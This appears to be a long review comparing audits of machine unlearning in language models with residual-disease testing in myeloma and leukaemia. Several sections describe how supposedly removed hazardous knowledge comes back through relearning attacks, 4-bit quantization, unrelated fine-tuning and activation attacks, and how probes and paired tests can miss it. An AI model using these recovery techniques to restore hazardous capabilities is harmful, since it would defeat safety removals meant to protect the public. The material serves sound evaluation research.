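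In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested for traces of memorised text. A classifier can easily distinguish a memorised passage from another passage by its words alone, so doing so isn't evidence of memorisation. They therefore trained their classifier on several memorised passages and close paraphrases, then tested it on a memorised passage it had never seen. To succeed, it had to detect something that memorised passages have in common.

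Their clearest result comes from a very small model that they trained to recite planted secrets. They then trained a copy of it to imitate a model that had never learned the secrets, and the copy's probability of reciting one fell to 0.0026%. The classifier was still right 92% of the time on the copy, compared with at most 66% on the model that had never learned the secrets. On a similar model with a single secret, four of five published unlearning methods stopped the recitation, but the classifier remained 100% accurate after all five.

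The evidence from an ordinary pretrained model is weaker. On a 70-million-parameter model, the classifier's accuracy at the deepest layer was 93% before unlearning and 86–93% after four published methods. But when Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels to remove any real signal, the best accuracy across five layers reached 93% in at least one shuffle in twenty. A single layer would reach 93% less often, but with so few passages a high percentage can arise by chance.

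Rupa and Andy also found that a probe's accuracy can wrongly suggest that knowledge has been removed. After one kind of training, a new classifier put every passage in the wrong category, for an accuracy of 0%. The two categories were still perfectly distinct, and swapping the labels would recover them, but an auditor who expects accuracy to fall when knowledge disappears might approve the model. They therefore recommend reporting whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the result for shuffled labels.

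*Erased, but Not Gone* compared seven unlearning methods for image classifiers with ten retrained references on six internal measures. With four of the methods, the model recognised none of the forgotten images and still classified at least 97% of the others correctly, so its outputs looked almost ideal. All six measures flagged three of these four methods. Four measures also flagged the fourth method, POUR-P, and the other two were inconclusive. Across all seven methods, 40 of the 42 comparisons produced a flag.

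### When two tests miss the same thing

The usual case for pairing tests is arithmetic. Suppose that each of two tests misses 20% of the models that still hold dangerous knowledge, and that a model fails the audit if either test is positive. If the misses are independent, both tests miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the same models fool both tests, the pair misses 20%, and the second test has added nothing. In general, two tests with miss rates a and b both miss a share of

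ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 20%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. The share can also fall below 4% if one test tends to catch exactly what the other misses, which is the best reason to choose tests with different blind spots.

In Medina and colleagues' results, sequencing and flow cytometry tended to miss the same patients. Of the 31 patients whose disease progressed, seven had tested negative by sequencing and six by flow cytometry. Five were negative on both. If the tests missed patients independently, we would expect one or two, and would see five less than once in a thousand times. The correlation between the misses was about 0.7, so the pair missed 16% of the patients who progressed, rather than the roughly 4% expected if the misses were independent.

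The patients' records show some of the reasons. Two of the five had disease outside the marrow, where neither test could find it. Another relapsed after more than three years of negative tests and a year after stopping treatment. This calculation counts a negative result before a relapse as a miss, so some misses may have been disease too sparse for any marrow test to detect. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the biology, since two tests on marrow from the same hip can both miss disease that the needle didn't reach.

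The evidence on whether tests of language models fail together is less direct. Fan and colleagues found that unlearning methods that resisted adversarial prompts also tended to resist relearning on the forgotten subject, though the link with resistance to training on unrelated tasks was weaker. They suggest that adversarial prompts and relearning both work by activating what the model retains about the subject. If so, a model that withstands one is more likely to withstand the other, and passing both is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than passing two independent tests.

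Damage to the model can also make several tests miss the same knowledge. Fan's team thinks that models treated with NPO and similar methods may resist adversarial prompts partly because they have lost some of their ability to write. Such a model could pass multiple-choice, free-text and adversarial tests because of this damage, while still having the knowledge. Similarly, a diluted marrow sample can cause both flow cytometry and sequencing to miss a patient's disease.

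Internal and output tests seem less likely to share this weakness. In Kaleem's experiments with invented birthplaces, even internal-state probes and relearning tests gave different results for the same unlearned models. But disagreement alone does not give a miss rate. To estimate how often two tests miss together, researchers would need results for each of many models known to hold the knowledge and conceal it. They could not work this out from average scores for each test or correlations between tests.

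### More tests, more false alarms

If one positive test is enough to fail a model, false alarms accumulate across tests as they do across answer formats. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would wrongly fail 19% of clean models. If the false alarms have a common cause, the combined rate is lower, possibly as low as 5%.

Combining tests works worst when they miss the same models but raise false alarms on different ones. The table assumes that each test misses 20% of models with the knowledge and raises false alarms on 10% of those without it. The last column also assumes a 50% chance, before testing, that the model has the knowledge.

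| Tests | Missed | False alarms | Chance that knowledge remains after all-negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Two tests, all errors independent | 4% | 19% | 5% |
| Two tests, same misses, independent false alarms | 20% | 19% | 20% |

In the last row, the pair is slightly worse than a single test because it detects no more of the models that have the knowledge and wrongly flags nearly twice as many of those that don't.

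The image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone* show how this could happen. The researchers retrained a control model without the forgotten images and kept it out of the reference group. Five of the six internal measures showed nothing unusual about it, but the sixth was inconclusive. Requiring a clear pass on every measure would have meant rejecting a model that had never been trained on the images. The six measures also aren't independent evidence of a remnant, because all compare the same layer's activations with those of retrained models, and three use the same similarity score on the same forgotten images.

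If the two tests were independent, requiring both to be positive would reduce false alarms to 1% but miss 36% of the models that hold the knowledge. That is a bad tradeoff when the knowledge is dangerous. A tester can instead investigate after one positive result, and run the same test on a model that never learned the material.

### Whether a trace is usable knowledge

A trace of the knowledge inside a model may mean that someone could recover it, or the trace may be a by-product of training with no practical use. There is evidence for both.

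Goel and colleagues compared their measure of residual information with the success of two kinds of attack, one that trained the model further and one that altered its activations. Models with more residual information were easier to attack. The measure's correlation with attack success was 0.60–0.71 for further training and 0.45–0.56 for altered activations, higher in every case than that of a standard membership inference test. These correlations account for about 20–50% of the variation in attack success, so residual information is a useful warning sign but only roughly predicts how easily any one model can be attacked. Among the image classifiers, those treated with either of two unlearning methods that left internal traces also relearned the forgotten images faster than any retrained reference model did.

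However, Rupa and Andy showed that a trace can be separate from whatever produces the text. They removed the activation pattern that their classifier used at one layer. The classifier's advantage over its control at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the memorised passages, and the average probability it gave each token fell by no more than about 11%. Some of the signal does not come from memory, since an untrained model with random weights produced more than half the trained model's average signal, though in different layers. With one of the image-unlearning methods flagged on all six measures, none of three relearning runs recovered the forgotten images.

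A method can leave a smaller trace than others and still be easier to reverse. RMU left less residual information than any other method in Goel's study, but in Fan's it was generally easier to undo by relearning than NPO. The two studies used different models and removed different material, which may explain the difference. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a method that leaves a small trace in one audit will resist relearning in another.

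How much a probe reveals about remaining knowledge depends on what it predicts. Goel's classifiers predict whether a question belongs to the forget set, but a model could recognise a question's subject and still be unable to answer it. Rupa and Andy's classifier detects that a passage was memorised, but does not recover its words. The probes that Lynch's team used on the Harry Potter model predicted the correct answers to questions, which is much closer to the knowledge a removal claim concerns. Even then, the classifier may extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot use, and only a test in which the model has to produce the answer can show that it can use that information.

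## Following patients after a negative result

Surviving cancer cells matter to a patient if they later cause a relapse. Researchers can follow patients for years after a test and measure what share of relapses came after a negative result. This gives the test's clinical sensitivity, which no laboratory measurement can provide. It is harder to find out whether patients do better when doctors act on the results.

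### How often myeloma progresses after a negative test

*A large meta-analysis establishes the role of MRD negativity in long-term survival* (Munshi, Avet-Loiseau and colleagues, 2020) combined 44 studies that followed 8,098 myeloma patients for progression or death. The hazard ratio was 0.33, so at any given time MRD-negative patients progressed or died at about a third of the rate of MRD-positive patients. The hazard ratio for death alone was 0.45, based on 23 studies with 4,297 patients.

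Even at a third of the rate, many patients relapse. Among newly diagnosed patients who were fit enough for a stem cell transplant, 49% of those with a negative result had progressed or died within five years, compared with 76% of those with a positive one. Many of the tests in these studies were less sensitive than current ones, and the researchers had to reconstruct some of the patient data from published survival curves.

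Outcomes after a negative result vary with the test, the treatment and the length of follow-up. *Minimal residual disease assessment by multiparameter flow cytometry in transplant-eligible myeloma* reports on 321 patients from a European trial, followed for a median of 75 months. Five-year progression-free survival was 66% after a negative result and 31% after a positive one. A 2022 review by Ferla, Antonini and colleagues, subtitled *Promise and challenges for response-adapted therapy*, describes a Spanish trial that used a more sensitive form of flow cytometry. After a median of 40 months, only 7% of patients with undetectable disease had progressed, though that figure would probably rise with longer follow-up.

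The European figures also show that a test can separate patients into groups with clearly different risks and still miss most of those who relapse. Of the 321 patients, 244 tested negative. If 34% of them and 69% of the 77 who tested positive progressed or died within five years, that is about 83 and 53 patients respectively. The test's clinical sensitivity for this outcome was then only about 39%. This rough calculation counts deaths from other causes, but the figure is low mainly because three-quarters of the patients tested negative.

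### Patient-level data from randomised trials

In April 2024, two research teams presented data on individual trial patients to the US Food and Drug Administration. They counted a patient as negative only if the patient was also in complete response, usually about nine or twelve months after joining the trial. Their main measure was an odds ratio, which compares the odds of staying alive without progression beyond a given date.

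Landgren, Prior and colleagues (2024), in *EVIDENCE meta-analysis*, analysed eight trials with 4,907 newly diagnosed patients and found that the odds of being progression-free were 4.02 times as high for MRD-negative patients as for the others. If half of the others were progression-free at some date, about 80% of the MRD-negative patients would be. The median follow-up for progression was 29 months, which is short for a disease in which many remissions now last years.

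The second team collected data from 20 trials, with a median follow-up of 48.9 months. In *Minimal Residual Disease-Based End Point for Accelerated Assessment of Clinical Trials*, Shi, Paiva and colleagues (2025) used data from 4,773 patients in 11 of those trials and found odds ratios between 3.06 and 16.24 for different groups of patients.

When FDA (2024) reviewers combined the two teams' data, they got lower figures, between 2.85 and 7.67. They attribute the gap partly to differences in the trials included and partly to patients with no MRD result, whom the second team left out and the reviewers counted as positive. Some of these patients would probably have tested negative, so counting them as positive makes the positive and negative groups look more alike. For patients with relapsed or treatment-resistant myeloma, the second team's odds ratio was 16.24 and the reviewers' was below 8.

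### Deeper negative results

Patients with fewer remaining cancer cells generally stay well for longer. *Minimal Residual Disease Assessment in the Context of Multiple Myeloma Treatment* describes a study in which Martinez-Lopez and colleagues used sequencing to test 133 patients who had responded well to treatment. The test worked in 91% of them.

| Cancer cells found in the marrow | Median time to progression |
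|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000 | 27 months |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 48 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 80 months |

Munshi's team found the same trend when it grouped studies by the sensitivity of their tests. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.38 with a cut-off of one cell in 10,000, 0.31 at one in 100,000 and 0.22 at one in a million.

A simple growth model explains why depth matters. Suppose that a fraction R of marrow cells is cancerous after treatment, that doctors recognise a relapse when the fraction reaches B, and that the cancer doubles every d months. The time to relapse is

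T = d · log₂(B/R)

Reducing R tenfold adds about 3.3 doublings before relapse. That delays relapse by about ten months if the cells double every three months, or about twenty if they double every six. Real myeloma does not grow this steadily, especially while a patient is taking drugs. A cancer that responds well to treatment may also grow slowly afterwards, so the patients in the table may differ in growth rate as well as depth of response.

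Part of the improvement at stricter cut-offs comes from reclassifying patients. When a laboratory lowers its cut-off from one in 100,000 to one in a million, patients with levels between the two move from the negative group to the positive group. They tend to do worse than the patients who remain negative and better than those who were already positive. Average survival can therefore rise in both groups even though no patient lives longer.

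Even so, a more sensitive test gives an individual patient better information. Tartaglione and colleagues report that a negative result on a test that can detect one cancer cell in ten million may predict progression even better, although few laboratories can test at that level outside a trial. According to *From Spatial Heterogeneity to Real-Time Monitoring*, the international myeloma criteria added a stricter category in 2025, which requires a negative marrow test at one in a million, no cancer cells in the blood and no M-protein by mass spectrometry.

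### The same result in patients with different genetics

Some genetic changes found in myeloma cells at diagnosis predict a worse outcome. The ones that the international criteria treat as high-risk are the loss of part of chromosome 17 and two exchanges of material between chromosomes, according to *Minimal Residual Disease in Multiple Myeloma* (Medina-Herrera, Sarasquete and colleagues, 2023).

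A negative result is good news whether or not a patient has these changes. In Munshi's analysis, the hazard ratio was 0.45 for high-risk patients and 0.40 for standard-risk patients. But a hazard ratio describes risk relative to MRD-positive patients with the same genetics, and high-risk patients start from a worse position. If the ratio h stays constant over time, then

S_neg = (S_pos)^h

where S is the share of patients still alive without progression. Suppose that after five years this share is 40% among standard-risk patients with a positive result and 10% among high-risk ones. The formula then gives 69% for standard-risk patients with a negative result, but only 35% for high-risk ones. The same laboratory report would go with a 31% chance of progression or death in one patient and 65% in another.

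One possible reason is that the remaining cells grow at different rates in different patients. In the growth model, if two patients have the same undetectable fraction R but one patient's cells double twice as fast, that patient relapses in half the time. The remaining cells may also resist the next drug.

The evidence is mixed on whether a negative result can outweigh high-risk genetics. Ferla and colleagues conclude that in the Spanish trial, undetectable disease outweighed poor features at diagnosis, including high-risk genetics. In the American MASTER trial, however, the disease often progressed in the highest-risk patients despite negative results. Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal residual disease response-adapted therapy in newly diagnosed multiple myeloma (MASTER)*, report on 123 patients, about 70% of whom had two consecutive negative results and then stopped treatment. Two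 years after stopping, the disease had progressed in about 9% of those with at most one high-risk genetic abnormality and in 47% of those with two or more.

This may be because the Spanish patients went on to maintenance treatment, which could have held back the remaining cells, while the MASTER patients in this comparison had stopped treatment. The group with several abnormalities was also small, so 47% is imprecise.

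### Negative results that last

A second negative test reduces the chance that the first was a sampling accident, though less so if the doctor keeps sampling the same healthy area. It also gives information about growth. Suppose that an assay has a detection limit L and that a patient tests negative twice, t months apart. If the cancer was growing steadily with a doubling time of d, the level at the first test can have been no higher than

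L · 2^(−t/d)

If a patient has two negative results a year apart, the level at the first test was below 1/64 of the detection limit for a cancer that doubles every two months, but only below half the limit for one that doubles once a year. Repeated negative results are therefore much better at ruling out fast-growing disease than slow-growing disease.

Studies of patients show that how long a negative result lasts matters. Medina-Herrera and colleagues describe a British trial, Myeloma XI, in which doctors tested patients repeatedly after a transplant. Those who stayed negative over the first nine months, or changed from positive to negative, survived longest without progression. In another study they cite, patients who stayed negative for two years of maintenance treatment had a lower risk of progression than those who stayed positive or became positive again.

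In Munshi's analysis, the hazard ratio for negative patients was 0.34 when doctors tested before maintenance treatment and 0.21 when they tested a year after it began. Both figures come from single tests, and the researchers found too few studies of sustained negativity to combine.

Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate the predictive value of a sustained negative result. A patient has to stay in remission for a year to have two negative results a year apart, so anyone who relapses sooner can't enter the "sustained" group. Researchers can avoid this by starting follow-up at the second test and comparing only patients who were still in remission then.

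A single early result can also be too pessimistic. In the European trial, 42% of patients who were positive before maintenance treatment became negative after a year on the drug lenalidomide. In Myeloma XI, which randomly assigned patients to lenalidomide or no maintenance, 30% of positive patients became negative with the drug and 17% without it. A result applies to the day the sample was taken, and both the cancer and the treatment continue afterwards.

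### Stopping treatment in chronic myeloid leukaemia

The clearest evidence that a cancer can remain when tests no longer detect it comes from another blood cancer, chronic myeloid leukaemia. Its cells carry an abnormal fused gene, BCR-ABL1, which makes them multiply. Daily tablets such as imatinib block the gene's protein, and in many patients who take them, a sensitive blood test eventually can no longer find the gene's RNA. For years, doctors did not know whether these patients still needed the tablets, so researchers asked some patients to stop taking them.

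The French STIM trial enrolled 100 patients who had taken imatinib for at least three years and whose disease had been undetectable for at least two. *Long-Term Follow-Up of the French Stop Imatinib (STIM1) Study* (Etienne et al., 2017) reports that the leukaemia became detectable again and met the trial's definition of relapse in 61 patients. The share of patients free of relapse was 43% after six months and only slightly lower, at 38%, after five years.

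EURO-SKI was much larger and accepted patients with very low but detectable disease. Patients needed at least three years on this type of drug and at least one year with BCR-ABL1 at or below 0.01% on the standard scale. Saussele and colleagues (2018), in *Discontinuation of tyrosine kinase inhibitor therapy in chronic myeloid leukaemia (EURO-SKI)*, followed 755 patients for a median of 27 months. The share without a relapse was 61% after six months and 50% after two years.

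EURO-SKI counted patients as relapsed only when BCR-ABL1 rose above 0.1%, whereas STIM also counted smaller rises if a second test confirmed them. Some patients in remission by EURO-SKI's definition could therefore have counted as relapsed in STIM, so EURO-SKI's better figures don't mean that detectable disease is safer.

In EURO-SKI, duration again helped predict the outcome. Among patients whose first drug was imatinib, each additional year of deep response before stopping raised the odds of remaining in remission at six months by about 13%, and each additional year of treatment raised them by about 14%. Patients treated for longer had usually also been in deep response for longer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

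When doctors wrongly took a negative result to mean the disease was gone, the relapse was rarely dangerous, because frequent tests caught it early and the original drug still worked. In STIM, 57 of the 61 patients who relapsed restarted treatment, and 55 reached undetectable levels again. None progressed to an advanced stage of the disease.

The timing of the relapses shaped the testing schedule. In EURO-SKI, about 6.5% of the original group relapsed per month in the first half-year, but only about 0.6% per month over the next year and a half. The 2020 guidelines from the European LeukemiaNet, a research network, recommend testing monthly for the first six months after stopping treatment, every two months for the rest of the first year, and every three months indefinitely after that.

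Patients who never relapse may still have leukaemia cells. In the Australian TWISTER study, 40 patients stopped imatinib after at least two years of undetectable disease, and about 47% were still in remission two years later. *Safety and efficacy of imatinib cessation for CML patients with stable undetectable minimal residual disease* (Ross et al., 2013) reports the results of a more sensitive test, which looked for the DNA break specific to each patient's leukaemia. The test found the original leukaemia in all the patients whose routine tests had stayed negative, in some cases years after they had stopped the drug.

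The routine test could not show that the leukaemia was gone, but these patients did not need it to be gone to stay well. Researchers suspect that the immune system controls the remaining cells or that those cells cannot restart the disease. Neither the routine test nor the DNA test could reliably predict which patients would relapse.

### Repeated tests after bowel cancer surgery

Solid tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and after an operation these fragments can reveal cancer too small to appear on a scan. In *Minimal Residual Disease Detection using a Plasma-only Circulating Tumor DNA Assay in Patients with Colorectal Cancer*, Parikh and colleagues (2021) measured how much repeated testing adds to a single test.

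The researchers took a blood sample about a month after patients had finished treatment and followed them for more than a year. Fifteen patients had tumour DNA in that sample, and the cancer returned in all 15. Of the 49 who tested negative, 12 relapsed. The single test therefore identified 15 of the 27 relapses, a clinical sensitivity of 55.6%. Including later samples raised the sensitivity to 69%, and it was 91% among patients who had given a sample within four months of relapse.

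The 91% figure covers only samples taken within four months of a relapse, which researchers can select only after the relapse has happened. A clinic could hope for that sensitivity if it tested every patient often enough to have a recent sample whenever a relapse occurred. A test close to a relapse also gives doctors less time to act on the result. There were only 27 relapses, so the true sensitivity of the single test could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 72%.

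None of the 37 patients who stayed well had a positive result in the first sample, so the specificity was 100%. But the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%, by the same arithmetic as for a clean marrow sample. Repeated testing gives each patient more chances of a false alarm, so a clinic that tests every three months needs a much lower false-alarm rate per test than one that tests once.

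### Why a good predictor may be a poor guide to treatment

A test can predict relapse accurately without helping anyone prevent it. Patients with slow-growing, drug-sensitive myeloma are more likely to test negative and also more likely to live long. That alone would link negative results to survival, even if a drug that made more patients test negative did not lengthen their lives and changing treatment after a positive result did not help.

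The data presented to the FDA allow a partial check because they cover many randomised trials, so reviewers could see whether the drugs that increased negative results most also delayed progression most. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in one effect that the other explains. R² is 1 if the effect on MRD perfectly predicts the effect on progression, and 0 if it predicts nothing. The table compares R² with the link between MRD and progression in individual patients, using MRD results at twelve months. The two R² figures in each row come from different statistical methods.

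| Patients | Odds ratio in individual patients | R² across trial comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Newly diagnosed, fit for a transplant | 3.39 | 0.35 and 0.45 |
| Newly diagnosed, not fit for a transplant | 7.30 | 0.83 and 0.82 |
| Relapsed or resistant to treatment | 7.67 | 0.00 and below 0.01 |

The group with the strongest link in individual patients had no link across trials. That result rests on only four comparisons, and the reviewers note that such estimates may be poor with six or fewer. In some trials of relapsed patients, fewer than 5% of those on the older treatment became MRD-negative, which also makes the effect on MRD hard to measure. Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy*, found a similar pattern in trials with 15,304 patients. In newly diagnosed patients, drugs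 that increased negative results also tended to delay progression, but in relapsed patients the link was weak and not statistically significant.

The evidence on survival is less certain still. In the data from Landgren's team, four of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant increase in negative results. Three of those four also showed a significant gain in survival, while none of the other four did. But the reviewers, who analysed more trials, concluded that they had not shown an association between the effect on negative results and the effect on survival for any of the three groups.

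A drug can clear cancer cells and still harm patients in ways that no test for those cells would detect. In the BELLINI trial, relapsed patients received a standard drug combination with or without venetoclax. Patients given venetoclax were more likely to become MRD-negative and went longer before their disease progressed, but their overall survival was worse.

### Trials of acting on the results

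A fair test of monitoring assigns patients at random to be monitored or not. Without random assignment, monitored patients may be healthier than the others or treated at better hospitals. They can also appear to survive longer after a relapse because the test finds the relapse sooner, even if they die on the same day they would have without monitoring. Counting survival from the date of random assignment removes that error.

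Two British trials, AML17 and AML19, made this comparison in acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. *Molecular monitoring versus standard clinical care in younger adults with acute myeloid leukaemia* (2025) reports on more than 600 patients whose leukaemia had a genetic marker that a sensitive test could follow. Some had regular molecular tests, and their doctors received the results. The others had standard care without the tests. Overall survival was no better with monitoring.

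Monitoring did appear to help patients whose leukaemia had both an NPM1 mutation and a change called FLT3-ITD. Their death rate was about half that of similar patients who weren't monitored. Their leukaemia tends to relapse quickly, so early warning may have mattered more for them. But this finding is weaker evidence than the trial's main result of no overall effect, because chance can produce a difference in one subgroup when researchers examine several.

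The trials tested monitoring together with the treatments doctors chose in response. Early detection lengthens life only if treatment works better when it starts early. The overall result could therefore mean that the test was accurate but no treatment was effective enough against the relapses it found, and a better drug could change the result. The trials still show that a test can predict relapse without helping the patients who are tested.

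Much of the evidence on acting on MRD results in myeloma comes from non-randomized studies. Martinez-Lopez, Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *Making clinical decisions based on measurable residual disease improves the outcome*, reviewed the records of 400 patients. Doctors had changed treatment for 67 of them because of an MRD result, and these patients went a median of 104 months without progression, compared with 62 months for the rest. Despite the paper's title, this comparison can't establish that the changes caused the difference. A patient had to stay in remission long enough for a doctor to test and respond, and doctors may have chosen to change treatment for patients who were likely to do well anyway.

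The MASTER trial had no comparison group, so it shows how many patients progressed after stopping treatment but not how many would have progressed if they had continued. The result is still a useful warning for patients with several high-risk abnormalities, because nearly half of them progressed within two years, which is a poor outcome whatever the alternative.

*Measurable Residual Disease–Guided Therapy in Newly Diagnosed Myeloma* (Perrot et al., 2025) reports on MIDAS, a French-led trial in which MRD results determined which treatments were compared. The trial randomly assigned patients who were negative at one in 100,000 after initial treatment to either a transplant or more drug treatment. Before maintenance began, 86% of the transplant group and 84% of the drug group were negative at one in a million. For patients who were still positive after initial treatment, two transplants did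 no better than one transplant with more drugs.

These results suggest that some patients with an early negative result could delay or avoid a transplant. But the outcome measured was another MRD test, so longer follow-up is needed to learn whether the two groups survive equally well. MIDAS also cannot show whether MRD-guided treatment is better than ordinary treatment, because everyone in the trial received MRD-guided treatment.

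An American trial, DRAMMATIC, tests more directly whether a negative result makes it safe to stop treatment. It randomly assigns patients who are MRD-negative after two years of maintenance treatment to stop or continue. If those who stop survive as long as those who continue, a negative result will have helped doctors spare patients unnecessary treatment. The trial cannot show that stopping is safe for patients who have been negative for a shorter time, or for those whose test was less sensitive.

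In October 2026, Tartaglione and colleagues still described using MRD to guide individual treatment as under investigation. Fulciniti, Munshi and Martinez-Lopez (2015), in *Deep Response in Multiple Myeloma*, had argued that it would be safer to base decisions on positive results than on negative ones, because a needle can miss patchy disease. A positive result is direct evidence that cancer cells remain, but a doctor still needs evidence that stronger treatment will help.

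## Retesting models after later changes

A model's weights stay fixed until someone changes them, unlike surviving cancer cells, which can multiply by themselves. Repeating the same test on the same weights a year later will give the same result, apart from any randomness in how the model generates its answers.

But people often train models further, compress them to run on cheaper computers, or merge several models by combining their weights into one. They also connect models to search engines and document collections, which can supply knowledge that the weights lack. Even if nobody changes the model, researchers may develop a better test and find knowledge that earlier tests missed.

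### A better test on an unchanged model

Along with WMDP, Li and colleagues released a seven-billion-parameter model they had treated with RMU. Later the same year, Deeb and Roger (2024) retested that model in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on hazardous questions. They started from the same unlearned weights that Li's team had tested but reached a different conclusion.

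The test uses facts that can't be inferred from one another. The tester trains an unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts it was meant to lose, then asks about the remaining fifth. If the model answers those correctly more often than chance allows, it must have retained them, because the training did not supply them. This avoids most of the risk of teaching the model the answers.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on a model with eight billion parameters. They used dates of historical events, general knowledge questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, all of which covered knowledge from the model's original training. Their main results come from models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. They measured

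recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after the extra training) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 75%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, which is 82% of the way from guessing to the original score.

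The researchers also checked the test on models whose contents they knew, using random birthdays of invented people. A model that had never learned the birthdays got at most 31.2% right after the extra training, so the training taught it little. They then built a model that had learned the birthdays but hid them. The extra training raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

When Deeb and Roger applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the birthdays, the recovery rate for two of them was below 35%, close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get. They suspect that facts a model learns in a short extra round of training are easier to remove than facts from its original training. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts in this way, may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for real hazardous knowledge. But they had only one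 set of added facts, so the explanation is tentative.

A model that passes this test may still contain the knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also needs a list of independent facts, so it doesn't work for general skills such as programming.

### Compression that brings knowledge back

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compressed models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. For unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities, tests detected an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to 4 bits. In one case, the share rose from 13% to about 89%. Since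 compression adds no knowledge, most of the targeted knowledge must have survived unlearning.

The likely explanation is rounding. A standard form of compression replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring sign. The step Δ is 16 times as large at 4 bits as at 8 bits. Methods that protect other abilities change each weight very little, so the original and unlearned weights often round to the same value. *QUAIL* (2026) makes the same argument for a slightly different rounding formula.

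If weights are spread evenly within each rounding step of size Δ, a small change δ alters a weight's rounded value with a probability of about δ/Δ. A change of one-hundredth of a 4-bit step would alter about 1% of the rounded weights at 4 bits, but about 16% at 8 bits. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates weight changes of around 0.000001 in an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with a 4-bit step of about 0.00084. At 4 bits, only about one rounded weight in 840 would then change.

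Later experiments fit this explanation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that results at 8 bits were generally close to those at full precision, while 4-bit compression did the most damage. Forgetting by gradient ascent alone survived at 4 bits, but with heavy losses in the model's other abilities.

The results for hazardous knowledge are more encouraging. Fan and colleagues compressed models treated with NPO and RMU, then measured both the knowledge meant to be removed and the knowledge meant to be kept. The MUSE figures are word-overlap scores, and the percentages are multiple-choice accuracy.

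| Method and test | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, forgotten books (MUSE) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.3 |
| NPO, retained material (MUSE) | 55.3 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
| RMU, forgotten books (MUSE) | 24.4 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
| RMU, retained material (MUSE) | 59.6 | 55.8 | 25.8 |
| NPO, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| NPO, general knowledge | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| RMU, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 27% | 27% | 26% |
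| RMU, general knowledge | 60% | 59% | 56% |

At 4 bits, the NPO model regained much of its knowledge of the books. The RMU model appeared to lose more of this knowledge, but its score on the material it was meant to keep also fell by more than half, so the compression had probably just damaged it. Neither model regained hazardous knowledge on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. *KUDA* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, also found that WMDP knowledge stayed removed at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. These results are a reason not to apply Zhang's 83% to dangerous knowledge, though they cover only a few methods.

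### Further training on unrelated subjects

Companies often train a model on their own material to adapt it to a particular job. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments with invented authors, training could restore forgotten names even when the training data did not contain them. Fan's team tested whether ordinary training also restores hazardous knowledge. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP for a 14-billion-parameter model. The range covers three separate unrelated tasks.

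| Method | After unlearning | After training on an unrelated task | After training on the forgotten subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 36% | 53–70% | 69% |
| RMU | 32% | 32–36% | 79% |

A company could therefore undo much of NPO's apparent effect by accident. RMU withstood unrelated training far better than NPO, but did worse when the training covered the forgotten subject. A developer who retested with only one kind of training could rank either method first, depending on which kind they used.

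Some of the rise in the NPO model's score may come from better guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model can score well above 25% without knowing any biology. NPO had also damaged the model so badly that it solved none of the problems in a school mathematics test, and further training may have restored its basic ability to answer questions. Neither explanation makes the original 36% good evidence of removal, and the damage may have hidden knowledge that the model still had.

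*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers one explanation of how unrelated training can restore knowledge. The researchers erased concepts from small, simplified networks and then trained the networks on other concepts. This later training moved the weights in almost the opposite direction from the erasure. Large language models are much more complicated, so this explanation may not apply to them.

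*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies the same kind of recovery in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts as links between entities. The unlearned model receives an update that contains none of the forgotten facts, and a retrained reference model receives the same update and serves as the control.

A later round of unlearning can also undo an earlier removal. *CATA* (2026) describes a model that unlearned several classes one after another. Its accuracy on each class fell sharply after that class was removed, but partly recovered by the end of the series. A developer who removes chemistry knowledge from a model that has already unlearned virology would therefore need to retest its knowledge of virology.

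### Unlearning methods built to last

Several newer methods are designed to keep knowledge removed after later changes to a model. Fan's team compared four of them with the simpler methods they build on. Three generally held up better against further training and adversarial prompts. The fourth, which adds adversarial training to RMU, gave no consistent improvement. The gains also had a downside, as models treated with TAR, another method based on RMU, wrote much worse answers on unrelated tasks than models treated with RMU.

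Methods designed to withstand further training have done less well in other researchers' tests. O'Brien's team cites earlier studies in which TAR struggled to resist such training. Deeb and Roger trained a model that had been treated with RepNoise and recovered as much accuracy as they got from training the original model. A method that withstands the changes its designers tried may fail against others, so a claim that removal is durable should specify which changes it covers.

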